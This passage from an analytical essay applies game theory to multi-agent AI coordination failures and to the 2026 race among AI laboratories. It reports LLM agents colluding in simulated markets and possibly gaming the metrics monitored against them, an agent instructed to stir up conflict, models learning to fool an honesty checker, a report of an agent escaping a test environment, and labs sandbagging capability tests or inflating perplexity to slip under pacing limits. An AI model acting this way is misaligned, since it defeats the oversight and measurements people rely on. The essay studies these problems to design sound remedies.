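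A label should also be predictive, so cases that share it should behave alike. Broad labels can predict poorly. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety benchmarks covering three kinds of risk and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means none and 1 means identical rankings. None of the three risks was a multi-agent risk, but the result suggests that a single score for "agent safety" may not carry over from one kind of case to another.

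"Coordination failure" in the broad sense has a similar weakness. The models in Affonso's tests differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma than in games where players gain by matching their choices, so a good result in one kind of game was a poor predictor of results in the other. Separating the two kinds of game also lets us make a definite prediction about what an actor will do when it is sure that the others will cooperate.

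Correct answers to both questions may not be enough to predict the outcome. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 agents began at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. An analyst would give all three populations the same labels, since they faced the same game and the same kind of selection. The outcome also depended on the models' initial behaviour, much as the hunters' starting point determined whether copying spread stag hunting or eliminated it.

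Finally, a classification should help somebody choose a remedy. *Institutional AI* proposes shared standards for miscoordination, but for dilemmas it proposes sanctions larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules. Putting both problems in one category hides that difference. Even two categories don't separate a dilemma among a fixed set of firms from one that keeps attracting less careful firms, and these may need the same penalty but different coverage. How a harm is classified can also affect whether anyone looks for a remedy. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents, multi-agent risks were among the subdomains that the fewest documents covered.

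By these standards, asking two questions is the best of the three options. Analysts agree somewhat less when they use it, but it separates cases that behave differently and need different responses. The broad label is still a reasonable first description when nobody knows the payoffs, as long as nobody uses it to choose a remedy.

Analysts also need to be able to leave an answer open. For the drained energy reserve, the form is undecided because either impatience or a misunderstanding could explain the result. The cause is also undecided. There was no selection among the agents and no training during the runs, but the experiment did not test whether the models' earlier training made them short-sighted.

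## Matching the response to the diagnosis

A remedy can change what actors expect of one another, what they gain from each choice, or which actors grow. If we know whether a better outcome would last and what pushes behaviour away from it, we can rule out many remedies before trying them.

| Diagnosis | Sign | Response | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure in the narrow sense | Actors cooperate once they are sure the others will | Messages, a shared standard or assigned roles | Different groups adopt standards that don't fit together |
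| Social dilemma | Actors defect even when they are sure the others will cooperate | Charges, penalties or binding contracts | The penalty is too small, or violators escape it |
| Selection | Actors that do more harm grow faster | Minimum rules for everyone, limits on entry, or a charge that cancels the advantage | Newcomers operate outside the rules |
| Training on a flawed measure | Harm rises with the training score | A different training reward | The model learns to satisfy the new measure without the intended behaviour |

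### Messages, standards and conventions

If actors have merely failed to match their choices, each needs only a reason to expect the others to make the right one. In one version of the job queue, an agent gets 30 jobs accepted if it sends slowly with the rest and 20 if it floods alone. An announcement that everyone will send slowly should work there, because no agent gains by ignoring it. The two cars trained in different countries would not need an announcement if their developers had agreed on one rule beforehand. Copies of one model that must do different tasks can use a convention, such as each taking the task whose number matches its own.

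A one-word message can be enough to raise cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt, with or without such a message beforehand. With the message, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent when each agent ran on a different model, and from 52.2 to 100 percent in groups made up of two same-family pairs.

Talk has also increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where it should help less. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small language models exchange one sentence before each of ten rounds. They tested four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, that arranged the same four payoffs differently. Joint cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game, although nothing bound the models to their messages.

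That result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The agents weren't told when the game would end, so the threat of retaliation could have supported cooperation. Some models also weren't responding to the payoffs. In a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched between cooperating and defecting every round in 591 of 600 runs without messages. Allowing messages helped break this pattern, but the pattern wasn't a response to an incentive to defect.

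### Changing what each choice is worth

In a social dilemma, reaching the better outcome requires changing the payoffs. On Pigou's two roads, drivers crowd onto the faster road because none of them counts the delay they cause to others. When half the drivers are on it, one more driver delays the rest by half an hour in total, so the right toll is worth half an hour of a driver's time. Half an hour of driving plus the toll then equals the hour on the other road, and nobody gains by switching.

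The toll cuts the average journey from 60 minutes to 45, but drivers are no better off until they get the revenue back. Each still gives up the equivalent of an hour, either in time alone or in time plus the toll. Sharing the revenue equally returns the equivalent of 15 minutes to every driver.

A toll 50% below or above the right size still achieves three quarters of the possible saving, cutting the average journey to about 49 minutes. In other dilemmas, a penalty that is too small may not change behaviour at all. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where betraying a cooperator gains a player 2, both players still defect if the fine for defecting is 0.9.

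Penalties must also allow for violations that nobody catches. The governance proposal *Institutional AI* recommends changing agents' payoffs instead of relying on instructions, and a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, gives a condition for deterring collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the gain from the violation. In the version of the job queue where a lone flooder gets 80 jobs accepted instead of 30, the gain is 50 jobs. If a monitor catches one flooder in four, the penalty has to cost at least 200 jobs. The queue's operator could avoid this calculation by capping each agent's request rate, which makes flooding impossible.

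### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making cooperation rewarding. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

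A contract in their test sets payments between players based on their actions. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also earns 1.5, more than the 1 from also defecting, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

A mediator plays for any player who delegates the decision to it. It might cooperate when both players delegate and defect when only one does, so nobody who delegates ends up cooperating alone. The agents drafted the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves, then voted on which to use.

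The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which models that earn more become more common.

| | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% | not calculated |
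| Reputation, with records of partners' earlier partners too | 23% | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did badly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each of these mechanisms can in principle sustain cooperation, although those that rely on repeated play need a high enough chance of further rounds. But everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium, for example if all the players refuse to sign a contract, so they may still need to talk to agree to cooperate.

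### Written rules and enforced rules

The companion paper to *Institutional AI* tested whether a prohibition works without a penalty. Pairs of language-model firms repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, a setup economists call Cournot competition. Such firms tend to collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one good. Some pairs played without rules, some had a written ban on collusion in their instructions, and some faced enforcement by a program that monitored public market data. The program issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm as a last resort.

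| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Each column covers 90 runs. The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models, but it took 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty.

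The size of the improvement is uncertain because the collusion score uses two of the measures that the enforcement program monitored, market concentration and specialisation. Firms could have learned to keep those numbers down while limiting competition in other ways, a risk the paper acknowledges. Firms under enforcement also received regular notices with advice on returning to good standing, so they had more guidance as well as a reason to follow it. A run with the notices but no fines would separate the effect of the guidance from that of the fines.

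### Talk, moral prompts and laws in GovSim

GovSim, the shared-resource test that even the best models passed only about half the time, gives a longer record of attempted remedies for one problem. Five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, so agents who start with a full lake can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Each run lasts up to 12 simulated months.

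*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested what helps the agents last longer. Among the four models that did best, preventing the agents from talking raised overuse by 22 percent, because they had mostly used their conversations to agree on safe limits. The researchers also tested telling each agent what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. This was meant to prompt the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and the agents survived four months longer on average.

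However, the prompt also included the calculated sustainable limit. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, even the best picked a sustainable amount no more than 30 percent of the time. The prompt may therefore have helped by supplying a number that the agents couldn't calculate, rather than by appealing to morality.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) went further and let agents make binding laws in a version of GovSim where each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. After talking, an agent could propose a law written as a short program, which could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. The law took effect if a majority voted for it. The comparison groups could talk but not make laws, so the difference in outcomes between the groups reflects the laws.

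When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5 percent without laws and 75 percent with them. The increase is promising, but it could be due to chance after Rehm's correction for making six such comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could barely support five agents, the share was 5 percent with or without laws.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually yielded only 28 units a round, enough for four agents, and laws raised survival only from 0 to 2.5 percent. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but across all versions, proposals whose preview named the member to be expelled passed 1.6 percent of the time. In a controlled test of one such law, 8 percent of votes favoured it when it would expel a named member at once, compared with 55 percent when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody.

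A shared fund of 100 units worked better, raising survival to 27.5 percent. Five agents need 35 units a round, so a lake yielding 28 leaves them 7 short. The fund could cover that gap for 14 rounds. Groups with the fund almost stopped proposing expulsions. When a resource is too small for its users, adding to it may be easier than getting them to agree on who goes without.

### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

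In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents had no way to make or enforce rules. Human communities have often done better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) as showing that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, graduated sanctions and rules made at several levels. A graduated sanction starts small and grows with repeated violations, so one mistake doesn't ruin a member who is otherwise willing to cooperate.

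Software agents may not meet the conditions that make this work, one of which is a lasting identity. Suppose each violation earns an agent 10, and the penalties are a warning, then a fine of 20, then a fine of 40. An agent that commits three violations under one name gains 30 and pays 60, but if it returns under a new name after every warning, it gains the same 30 and pays nothing. The penalties deter it only if a new name costs more than 10, for instance because the agent forfeits a deposit when it gives up the old one.

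Speed also makes graduated sanctions difficult to apply. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue each sent 30 requests a second. If a monitor checked once a minute, such an agent would send 1,800 requests before its first warning and 3,600 before its first fine. Sanctions for fast agents therefore need automatic monitoring, or a hard limit that holds until a person can look at the case.

Sanctions also depend on the offender caring about the penalty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated town of ten Grok agents, one of which, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to stir up conflict. The researchers ran the simulation five times under each set of rules.

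| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions when a report is proven | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with a signed record that proves every valid report | 260 | 9 |
| The system blocks crimes before they happen | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions did not restrain Anchor, which welcomed being reported as more conflict. They may have restrained the other agents, but five runs are too few to be sure. Agents in this experiment also reported only a small fraction of crimes, so most offenders faced no penalty. Blocking harmful actions avoids both problems, but only when the system can recognise them in advance, which is easier for a punch than for a misleading sentence.

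### Changing who grows

When selection causes the harm, a remedy has to offset the whole difference in growth. If careless firms grow 5 percent faster than careful ones, a charge of 4.8 percent of their sales each period cancels the advantage. With a charge of 2.5 percent, careless firms that start with 1 percent of the market still reach half of it, but after about 196 periods instead of the 94 it would take without a charge. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, a toll set at half the right level permanently secures most of the benefit.

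Making safety checks compulsory for everyone has the same effect as a full charge, because careless firms no longer save money by skipping them. Limits on entry, such as licences, stop new firms from avoiding the rule. GovSim gives a small example of why newcomers matter. When Piatti and colleagues added an agent that sought only its own profit to a group of four that had shared the resource for three months, survival fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent.

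The last column of Tewolde and colleagues' results shows the effect of changing the payoffs while leaving selection running. Without a mechanism, selection worked against the most cooperative models, and the group kept only 2 percent of the possible gain. When repetition, contracts or mediation was added, selection favoured cooperative models and the group achieved nearly all of the gain. However, the calculation covers only six fixed models, whereas developers in a real market could enter with agents built to find loopholes in the contracts.

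When training supplies the pressure, the developer can change the reward, but any penalty must still be large enough to offset the gains from undetected violations. Suppose a misleading claim wins 6 more customers in every 100, and a checker catches a quarter of such claims. Training will favour the claim unless the penalty for each one caught exceeds the reward for winning 24 customers. Even then, the model may learn to make the misleading claims that the checker misses. The developer therefore needs a separate check that isn't used in training to find out whether the model has become more honest.

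### What the wrong response costs

Madmoun and Lahlou studied agents that talked to one another but could still gain by defecting. Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which players put tokens into a pool that the game multiplies and shares out equally. They could also pay to punish one another.

| Multiplier | | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Without messages | 48% | 184.4 |
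| 1.6 | With messages | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | Without messages | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | With messages | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 1.6, an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens. Messages raised contributions but cut payoffs by 31 percent, because agents that announced their good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages helped because an agent gets back the whole token and so gains nothing by keeping it.

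Judged by contributions alone, the messages would have looked successful in both cases. Trying talk first is often reasonable because it takes little effort, but only if a failed attempt would not do much damage and somebody is recording the payoffs.

Enforcing cooperation when a shared standard would be enough also wastes resources. In the original stag hunt, each hunter gains 1 by switching from hares to the stag. If the hunters each pay 0.6 for somebody to hold deposits and check who turned up, they lose more than half the benefit. If the fee were above 1, they would do better to keep hunting hares.

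Complicated remedies can also confuse the actors. When Tewolde and colleagues tried their mechanisms on a stag hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

Treating every situation as a dilemma can make agents needlessly suspicious. Before the public goods game, Madmoun and Lahlou gave some agents written lessons from shorter games in which defecting was the rational choice. One of these agents defected from the first round because it expected the others to do the same. Agents given the lessons earned 153.6 on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had no lessons and 251.1 for agents that went through the same shorter games but received bland advice instead. The content of the lessons therefore seems to have lowered earnings.

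### When cooperation harms outsiders

Every tool that helps actors cooperate can also help them collude. A deposit scheme that gets two players out of a prisoner's dilemma would hold the hog farmers' cartel together just as well, at the buyers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own mechanisms, which take only the players' payoffs into account.

The designer of such a tool should therefore add the outsiders to the payoff table before providing it. If cooperation would harm them, the right response may be to make it harder. Competition authorities do this by offering leniency to the first cartel member that reports the others, which gives every member a reason to defect.

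Banning private messages is not enough to prevent collusion. The firms in the Cournot experiment could not communicate directly, yet half the pairs without rules colluded severely. A platform could still limit what agents agree on, for instance by letting delivery agents exchange routes and arrival times but not prices. It would also need to monitor the prices.

### Who can act

A developer can fix a coordination failure among its own agents by giving them a common rule. When the agents come from several developers, any organisation can do the same, even without the power to punish, if they all expect each other to follow its standard. A single developer can also change its own training reward.

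In a social dilemma, a developer that restrains only its own agents may only benefit its rivals. Someone with authority over all the actors has to change the payoffs. This is often the operator of the platform the agents share, such as a queue or marketplace.

The platform must be honest, though. In a later part of the simulated town experiment, *Guardrails Between Agents* divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system that checked every action. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of their false accusations. A shared record that each organisation could verify for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so an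 independent test would be useful.

Responsibility for fixing a collective harm can move upwards, as in an imagined case from *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026). Three competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables end up empty in restaurants that are supposedly full. If one company stopped making these bookings, its users might switch to a rival. A restaurant could charge for unused tables, but diners might then book elsewhere. A city could remove that disadvantage by requiring every restaurant to charge.

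Regulators have the widest reach but are the slowest to act. Trivedi and colleagues point out that companies can change an AI system in days, while new laws and habits may take months or years. A ban on the current method for phantom bookings could be out of date before it takes effect. A charge on every reserved table that stays empty would also cover methods nobody has thought of yet.

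## Applying the tests to competition between AI laboratories

In 2026, several leading AI laboratories said they would prefer a slower pace of development but kept building stronger models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

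In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the labs, limit how fast AI can improve AI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

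Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit.

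### Who loses from the race

The labs' statements that they lose by racing are weak evidence, because such statements are easy to make. A lab slowing down while its rivals continue is better evidence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which the company says it did "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment. A company might want those improvements for its own benefit, so the delay doesn't prove that Anthropic gave anything up for the common good.

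David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, disputes that the labs are seeking a common good. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a similar complaint, that the labs want antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel".

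The labs' payoffs can't show whether an agreement to slow down would serve the public. Suppose that under such an agreement two labs gain 3 each and their customers lose 10 because products are delayed. If the public gains only 2 from the reduced danger, everyone together loses 2, and the agreement resembles the hog farmers' cartel. If the public gains 20, everyone together gains 16. The labs would favour the agreement in both cases.

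A slower pace may also suit the leader more than its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. That gives Anthropic a possible selfish motive, though it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It also means the other labs may value an agreement less.

### Two laboratories

The stability test asks whether a lab would keep waiting if it knew that the others were waiting too. Take two labs that can each wait or rush, with invented payoffs:

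| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| A rushes | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

T is a lab's payoff from rushing while the other waits. If T is 5, each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If shared danger cuts T to 3, the game is a stag hunt, because a lab that expects the other to wait gets 4 by waiting and only 3 by rushing. In the stag hunt, if lab B waits with probability p, lab A's expected payoff is 4p from waiting and 3p + (1 − p) from rushing, so waiting is at least as good when p is at least 1/2.

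The two versions differ only in how much danger a lab expects from rushing. Suppose rushing alone would be worth 5 if there were no danger, a disaster would reduce the lab's payoff by 10, and rushing alone raises the chance of disaster by d. Then T = 5 − 10d, and waiting is worthwhile only if p ≥ 1/(10d).

| Added chance of disaster from rushing alone | T | How likely the other lab must be to wait |
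|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Waiting never pays |
| 5% | 4.5 | Waiting never pays |
| 15% | 3.5 | 67% |
| 20% | 3 | 50% |
| 30% | 2 | 33% |

The game changes at d = 10 percent. d measures only the danger that rushing adds, which can be small even if AI is very dangerous. A lab that expects a disaster whether or not it rushes has a d near zero, so it will rush. A lab that puts d at 20 percent will also rush, with a T of 4.2, if it counts a disaster as a loss of only 4 because most of the harm would fall on other people.

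The labs' choices also depend on their beliefs about other developers. If a third developer would catch up while both labs waited, the value of waiting together might fall from 4 to 2.5. Rushing alone would then be better even at T = 3, and the labs would be back in a dilemma. Amodei makes a similar argument against a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The labs may also disagree about the danger. If A puts d at 20 percent and B at 5 percent, B will rush whatever A does. A should then rush as well, so convincing only A of the danger is not enough to make either lab wait.

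The game also assumes that joining a race already under way adds no danger. If joining added 20 percentage points to the risk, mutual rushing would be worth −1, which is worse than the 0 from waiting alone. With T at 3, a lab should then wait whatever its rival does. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Slowing down alone is a good choice in this last version of the game, but in the first two it gives a lab the worst payoff.

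More capable AI could move the game in either direction, since it may raise both the danger and the prize. Suppose d rises from 5 to 20 percent while the prize for rushing alone, before counting the danger, rises from 5 to 7. T then rises from 4.5 to 5, so the temptation to rush grows even though the danger quadruples. Repeated dealings between the labs would help less if one of them expected AI to start building its own successors, because the lab that won that round might not need to fear retaliation.

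*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so e measures the enmity between teams.

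Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It gains nothing from doing so if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), so the safest level at which the leader still wins is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, this level is 0.4 if e is 0.5 and 0.2 if e is 1.

In their 2013 model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. That is a possible drawback of publishing progress data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who first proposed the perplexity limits, accepted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But the model assumes that teams cannot agree to slow down, and labs that can make such an agreement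 need some information of this kind to check that the others are complying.

### Whether different leaders would race too

A single owner of both labs would have both wait, for a total of 8 instead of 2, so the race depends on the labs being separate. But merging them is an unattractive remedy because, according to OpenAI's proposal, competition prevents a concentration of power. The replacement test is more useful here. It checks whether a lab's new leaders would face the same pressure to rush as the old ones.

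Karpf blames a race "to win market share and attract investor cash", which would put pressure on any leader. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. If investors and customers reward speed, fast labs will grow by taking customers and investment from slow ones, even if every lab's leaders are sincere.

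Amodei agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that companies also race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This would be selection in favour of caution, but the evidence is one chief executive's experience of hiring, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

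The race to the top would also have to cancel the faster lab's growth advantage completely, because a smaller advantage would only delay that lab's takeover, as with the careless firms.

Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay is hard to interpret. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, which is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. However, the shares were already recovering before the announcement. They had been below $83 the week before, and an 8 percent rise to $98.85 implies a previous price of about $91.50. A six-week delay is also too short to show how investors would treat a lab that was always slower.

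### When the limit becomes a target

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of progress, which labs will then have a reason to manipulate. One possible measure is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss. Loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next, so lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want.

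Kaplan's first objection is that the measure leaves out what a model learns in the second stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's models. The score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
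| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second objection is that a lab could easily worsen its model's perplexity without making the model weaker, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur in text.

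A lab could also raise a model's loss in ways that are harder to spot. If the losses above are averages of natural logarithms, as in the formula, making 0.4 percent of the correct answers 1,000 times less likely would add 0.004 × ln 1,000, or about 0.028, which is enough to raise GPT-4.5's loss back to the level of the other three models. A lab under a limit wants a bad score, which is much easier to produce than the good score it usually wants, because a good score requires a better model.

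The third objection is that the limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage is more likely to make models depart from what people intend, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The agreement would then itself create optimisation pressure towards a possibly more dangerous way of building the same capabilities.

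Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov warns that this result may not carry over to the leading labs. If it does, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of their progress, and it would slow them less if they moved their effort into the second stage.

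Larsen and colleagues also warn that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If those discoveries cut the computing power needed for a given model to a quarter, a lab that broke the agreement could train as if it had four times its present computing power. In the two-lab game, T would rise for as long as the limit lasted, and an agreement that began as a stag hunt could turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

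Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit with a reasonable outside judge. They expect that people would notice the worst manipulation and that labs could improve the standard over time. The time gained might also outweigh the drawbacks of catching up later. Kaplan would instead track loss alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with auditors inside the labs. Manipulating several measures at once is harder, but a lab could train a model to do badly on a capability test, so the auditors would have to look for that too.

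### What each proposal assumes

| Proposal | Diagnosis it fits | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Labs may need to slow down together but lack the means | Labs would use the tools once they had them |
| Amodei's legislation | Social dilemma | Regulators can catch violations, and the rules reach every serious rival |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Coordination failure in the narrow sense, unless somebody adds penalties | Each lab would respect the limit if it were sure that the others did |
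| Kaplan's measures | Optimisation pressure on a flawed measure | Auditors can detect labs that make their models look weaker |
| Sacks's advice to slow down alone | No need for an agreement | Waiting alone is better than joining the race |

OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. We can't infer from this which game the labs are in, because a lab that waits alone gets 0 in both. The games differ in whether a lab would break the limit while every other lab kept it. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. An agreement with these gaps would last at T = 3 but not at T = 5.

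Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90. If a lab produced such a model every three months, 14 days would be about 15 percent of the interval and 60 to 90 days would be most or all of it. Anthropic evidently considers a short wait worthwhile whatever its rivals do, but not a long one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also anticipates that its figures would change if labs coordinated on pacing. Both facts fit a stag hunt as well as a dilemma, since in either game a lab's willingness to wait may depend on what the others do.

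One further test would be to offer the labs a binding contract that takes effect only when all of them have signed. A lab that prefers mutual waiting should sign in either game, so a refusal would cast doubt on its stated wish for a slower pace, or on the terms. A second test could separate the two games. Each lab would let outside evaluators confirm that it was waiting, with no penalty if it stopped waiting. A lab that rushed even though it knew the others were waiting would be in a dilemma, at least by its own estimate of the danger.

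Until somebody runs such tests, planning for a dilemma is safer, because voluntary limits would leave the most careful labs exposed if T turned out to be 5. A lab would then gain 1 by breaking the agreement. If evaluators caught one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4, which is the whole value of waiting together. If manipulated perplexity scores reduced the detection rate to one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

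Evaluators cannot impose such penalties themselves. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and banking supervisors because the supervisors have the force of government behind them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington. It may advance after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House could still oppose them.
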